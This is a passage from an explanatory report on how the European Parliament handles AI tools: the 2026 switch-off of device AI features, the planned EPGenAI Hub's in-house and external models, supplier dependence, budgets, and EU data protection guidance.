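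The Parliament can't treat everything in a negotiation as secret, though. In 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Parliament may not refuse as a general rule to release the compromise wording in trilogue tables. A private fallback position is more sensitive than that wording, which the institutions had already shared with each other.

### The switch-off of February 2026

In February 2026 the Parliament's IT department disabled the AI features built into the devices it issues to members and staff. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) lists writing assistants, text summaries, virtual assistants and web page summaries. Email and calendars kept working. The Next Web mentions tablets and smartphones among the affected devices, and Computing also includes laptops. The Parliament would not name the manufacturers or operating systems, saying that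 cybersecurity matters are sensitive.

The IT department disabled the features because some of them sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could have done itself. In an email quoted by Computing, it told staff that "the full extent of data shared with service providers is still being assessed". It thought it safer to keep the features off until it knew more. The OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026) notes that nobody had reported any harm.

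The department also advised members to review the AI settings on their own phones and tablets. It asked them not to expose work emails or documents to AI tools that scan content, and to be careful about giving third-party apps broad access to their data. It could only advise, because it doesn't control private devices.

According to Digital Watch's *AI features disabled on MEP tablets amid European Parliament security concerns*, the switch-off didn't affect most third-party apps. So an MEP who could no longer have her tablet summarise a confidential email could still paste it into ChatGPT. This distinction has some logic, because a chatbot user decides what to send, whereas a built-in feature may process a message before its owner has thought about the risk. But the ban did not address the habit of pasting confidential text into chatbots, which worried the committee chairs five months later.

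### What the EPGenAI Hub contains

The Parliament's longer-term answer is the EPGenAI Hub, but accounts of it differ. In July, The Next Web reported that users would choose a model based on how sensitive their task was. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small would run inside the Parliament's own systems, while the more powerful ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet would run outside them. Monitor's *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco* (2026) describes the test version in the same way, with ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet reached through external calls.

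In November, however, Stanciuc wrote that the hub runs on the Parliament's own systems and is for sensitive work. She wrote that ChatGPT, Claude and Llama will stay available for less sensitive tasks.

The accounts agree that sensitive text should stay on the Parliament's own computers. They differ on whether "the hub" includes the external models, but this may be only a matter of naming. The more substantive discrepancy is over Llama, which Meta lets people download, so the Parliament can run it on its own servers or use a copy that another company hosts. Stanciuc may have grouped it with the others because an American company makes it, or the Parliament may have changed its plans, since its press service said in July that the choice of models was under review.

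MEPs can't reliably judge whether an AI tool is safe by its brand. OpenAI makes both GPT-OSS, which the Parliament can run itself, and ChatGPT, which it can't. When an MEP's assistant gives a draft compromise to an in-house model, the text stays in the building or in the Parliament's own data centre. With an external model, the hub sends the text to a company's servers and returns the answer. A good contract can forbid training on the text and limit its storage, which makes the external model safer than a free account, but the text still leaves the Parliament.

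MEPs had asked for something stricter in a resolution of 29 April on Parliament's 2024 accounts. They called for AI tools for members and staff to be hosted on "on-premise infrastructure" to prevent leaks and disclosure to third parties (European Parliament, 2026). Only the in-house models meet that description. MEPs also asked in the resolution for access that protects sensitive data but allows the use of public information, and the external models fit that request better.

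By 5 December there was no public report that the rollout planned for September had begun, and on 5 November Stanciuc said the Parliament was still building the platform. The rollout has probably been delayed, although it may have started quietly in a few offices.

Data isn't necessarily safe on systems the Parliament runs itself. A breach of its recruitment application, PEOPLE, exposed identity documents, medical records and employment histories, some going back ten years. By the time of the April resolution, the Parliament had paid €51,874 to reimburse people who had to replace their passports or identity cards. The hub could become an even more attractive target than PEOPLE if it stores prompts from hundreds of political offices.

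Members may also worry about who inside the Parliament can read their stored conversations. A member may be less concerned about OpenAI than about an official or a rival group finding out what she asked. Unless the Parliament limits who can read the hub's records and how long it keeps them, some members will have a reason to keep using their private accounts.

### Fewer leaks, or more drafting by AI

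Supporters of an official tool can point out that about 2,100 people at the Parliament already use AI every day. Banning public chatbots without offering an alternative would mostly push that use onto private phones, where the IT department can't see it. The Commission has followed the same reasoning. Its research department gave staff the GPT@JRC platform, which *The Proof Is in the Eating* describes as safe access to leading models for more than 10,000 knowledge workers. The European Commission's *Commission launches a new general-purpose AI tool* (2024) presented GPT@EC, a Commission-wide successor, as an alternative to outside tools and a way to limit the risk of mishandling data.

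One concern, however, is that an official chatbot makes AI drafting seem acceptable. A cautious assistant who has avoided ChatGPT may start using AI once her employer provides it. One of the Parliament's workshops on the hub encouraged its use by promising to help staff "work smarter and faster".

Both sides can be right, because one is talking about leaks and the other about the amount of AI-written text. Suppose offices paste 1,000 sensitive texts a month into public chatbots before the hub opens. If AI use then doubled to 2,000 texts and 80% went to the in-house models, 400 would still go outside, 60% fewer than before. If the in-house share stayed at 80%, AI use would have to grow fivefold from its original level before as many texts left the Parliament as at the start.

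The hub would very probably reduce leaks if offices used it for most of their sensitive work. But in the example, the offices also write twice as much with AI, and committees would have to deal with the extra amendments.

Nobody has published figures showing which effect is larger. The Parliament could compare traffic from its network to public chatbots before and after the launch, without recording who sent it. This would miss private phones on mobile data, so the Parliament would also need to survey assistants anonymously.

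### American suppliers

Mistral is the only European company among those whose models the July reports list, though the Parliament's resolutions favour European providers. In April, MEPs said they were worried by the dominance of AI tools from outside the EU. The European Parliament's *Estimates of revenue and expenditure for the financial year 2027* (2026) calls for assessing the risks of non-European providers and, "where feasible", giving priority to European ones. In the resolution of 12 November, MEPs again said that EU institutions should prefer European providers, The Brussels Times reported.

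According to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the US government temporarily required Anthropic in June to block foreign nationals from its Claude Mythos and Fable models, and lifted the restriction after the company worked to address the government's concerns. At a hearing on 14 July, MEPs questioned Europe's reliance on American AI. The hub's list includes Claude Sonnet, which the IAPP does not name among the restricted models. But an office that builds its routine around an external model could lose access to it in the middle of a negotiation because of a US government decision.

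A downloaded model doesn't carry that risk. If the US government stopped Meta from serving Europeans, the Parliament's copy of Llama would keep working, and no text would have gone to Meta. The Parliament would still depend on Meta for new versions, and the model would have any political leanings it acquired in training.

Moving an American company's service to a data centre in Europe does not put its data beyond the reach of the US authorities, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets them demand data that an American company controls wherever it is stored. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee that the company would never have to hand French data to the US government, though he said this had not happened. A European provider would reduce this risk. The Parliament's press service said in July that European models were becoming available through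 cloud companies that the Commission had recently contracted.

### What a weaker local model costs

The hub's in-house models protect confidentiality best, but they may also make the most mistakes. The Next Web calls the external models more powerful, and in the test on Thai law one small model invented far more citations than the best commercial ones. That test doesn't show how the in-house models would perform. If they are clearly worse, a parliamentary assistant with a confidential legal question must either risk a leak or accept a higher risk of a wrong answer.

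She may also choose the wrong model, because she will be tempted to use the one that writes best when she has a compromise to finish late in the evening. The hub could make the in-house models the default and ask for confirmation before it sends anything outside, which would at least make her stop and think.

Often she can divide the work between an external model and an in-house one. She could ask the external model which EU laws require agencies to publish results, which reveals little, and then have the in-house model compare the confidential compromise with those laws. This protects her only if she words the external question carefully. Asking "What are the arguments for accepting five months instead of four?" would reveal the rapporteur's position even without quoting the draft. Local models should also be able to handle simpler jobs, such as shortening a justification.

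Better local models need computing power as well as good software. The Parliament's estimates for 2027 include €1 million for AI, about 0.5% of an IT budget of €202.4 million. The total may be higher, since other budget lines may cover some of the hub's servers. If €1 million is the total, the Parliament will have trouble offering hundreds of offices a local model they prefer to ChatGPT.

### What data protection guidance covers

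The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. Its current guidance, *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (28 October 2025), replaces a first version from 2024. The guidance allows institutions to use generative AI if their own rules permit it and they meet all the legal requirements.

Before using a system that handles personal data, an institution should define the purpose, find a legal basis and record who is responsible for what. It should examine the supplier's documents and, if the supplier processes data on its behalf, sign a data processing agreement. If the system is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, the institution must first carry out an impact assessment. If it can't reduce those risks by reasonable means, it should consult the EDPS. These checks may be one reason the hub is taking longer than planned.

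Running a model in-house doesn't remove these duties. The EDPS also expects institutions to verify that the model was not developed by unlawfully processing personal data. This is hard when the developer has not disclosed the training data in detail, even if the Parliament's copy sends no data outside.

The guidance protects some confidential papers much better than others. A constituent's letter about her asylum case is full of personal data, so all these safeguards apply. The rapporteur's note about accepting five months may contain no personal data, in which case data protection law would barely cover it. Yet its leak could change the law for the whole EU. The Parliament therefore needs a separate rule for political secrets, which the planned ban on putting sensitive files into public tools could provide.

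The Commission's 2023 guidelines set a simpler test by forbidding staff to give a public chatbot any personal data or any information that was not already public. An assistant can quickly check whether a text has been published, whereas deciding whether it is "sensitive" requires her to guess what a leak would do. But under this rule she could not paste in even a harmless amendment until she had tabled it, when it would be too late for help with the wording. The guidelines also told staff never to copy AI output directly into public documents, especially legally binding ones, which goes further than anything Metsola reportedly asked of MEPs. They applied only to Commission staff and to public tools, and the Commission has since built its own AI tools.

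### Metsola's concerns and the hub

Published accounts of Metsola's speech do not mention leaks. The hub mainly addresses Chiocchetti's concerns, which included confidentiality. It could also help with Metsola's call for openness if it gave members a short record of what they had used AI for, which they could attach to an amendment. Members who used a private chatbot would not have one, so the record could not replace a duty to disclose.

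A secure server doesn't improve a member's judgement, and a slanted suggestion or a wrong legal answer is as persuasive from the Parliament's own computers as from OpenAI's. When the Parliament chose Claude to answer the public's questions about its historical archive, *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, complained that the system could not accurately name the first president of the Commission. The model was an early one, but a more secure system could have made the same mistake.

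The hub also can't make members talk to each other. An MEP could use it to draft forty amendments without leaking any text or consulting a colleague. But it could serve Metsola's aim in one way that no public chatbot safely can. The evening before a meeting of shadow rapporteurs, a Latvian member could have an in-house model explain the confidential English compromise in her own language, then argue about it with the others the next morning.
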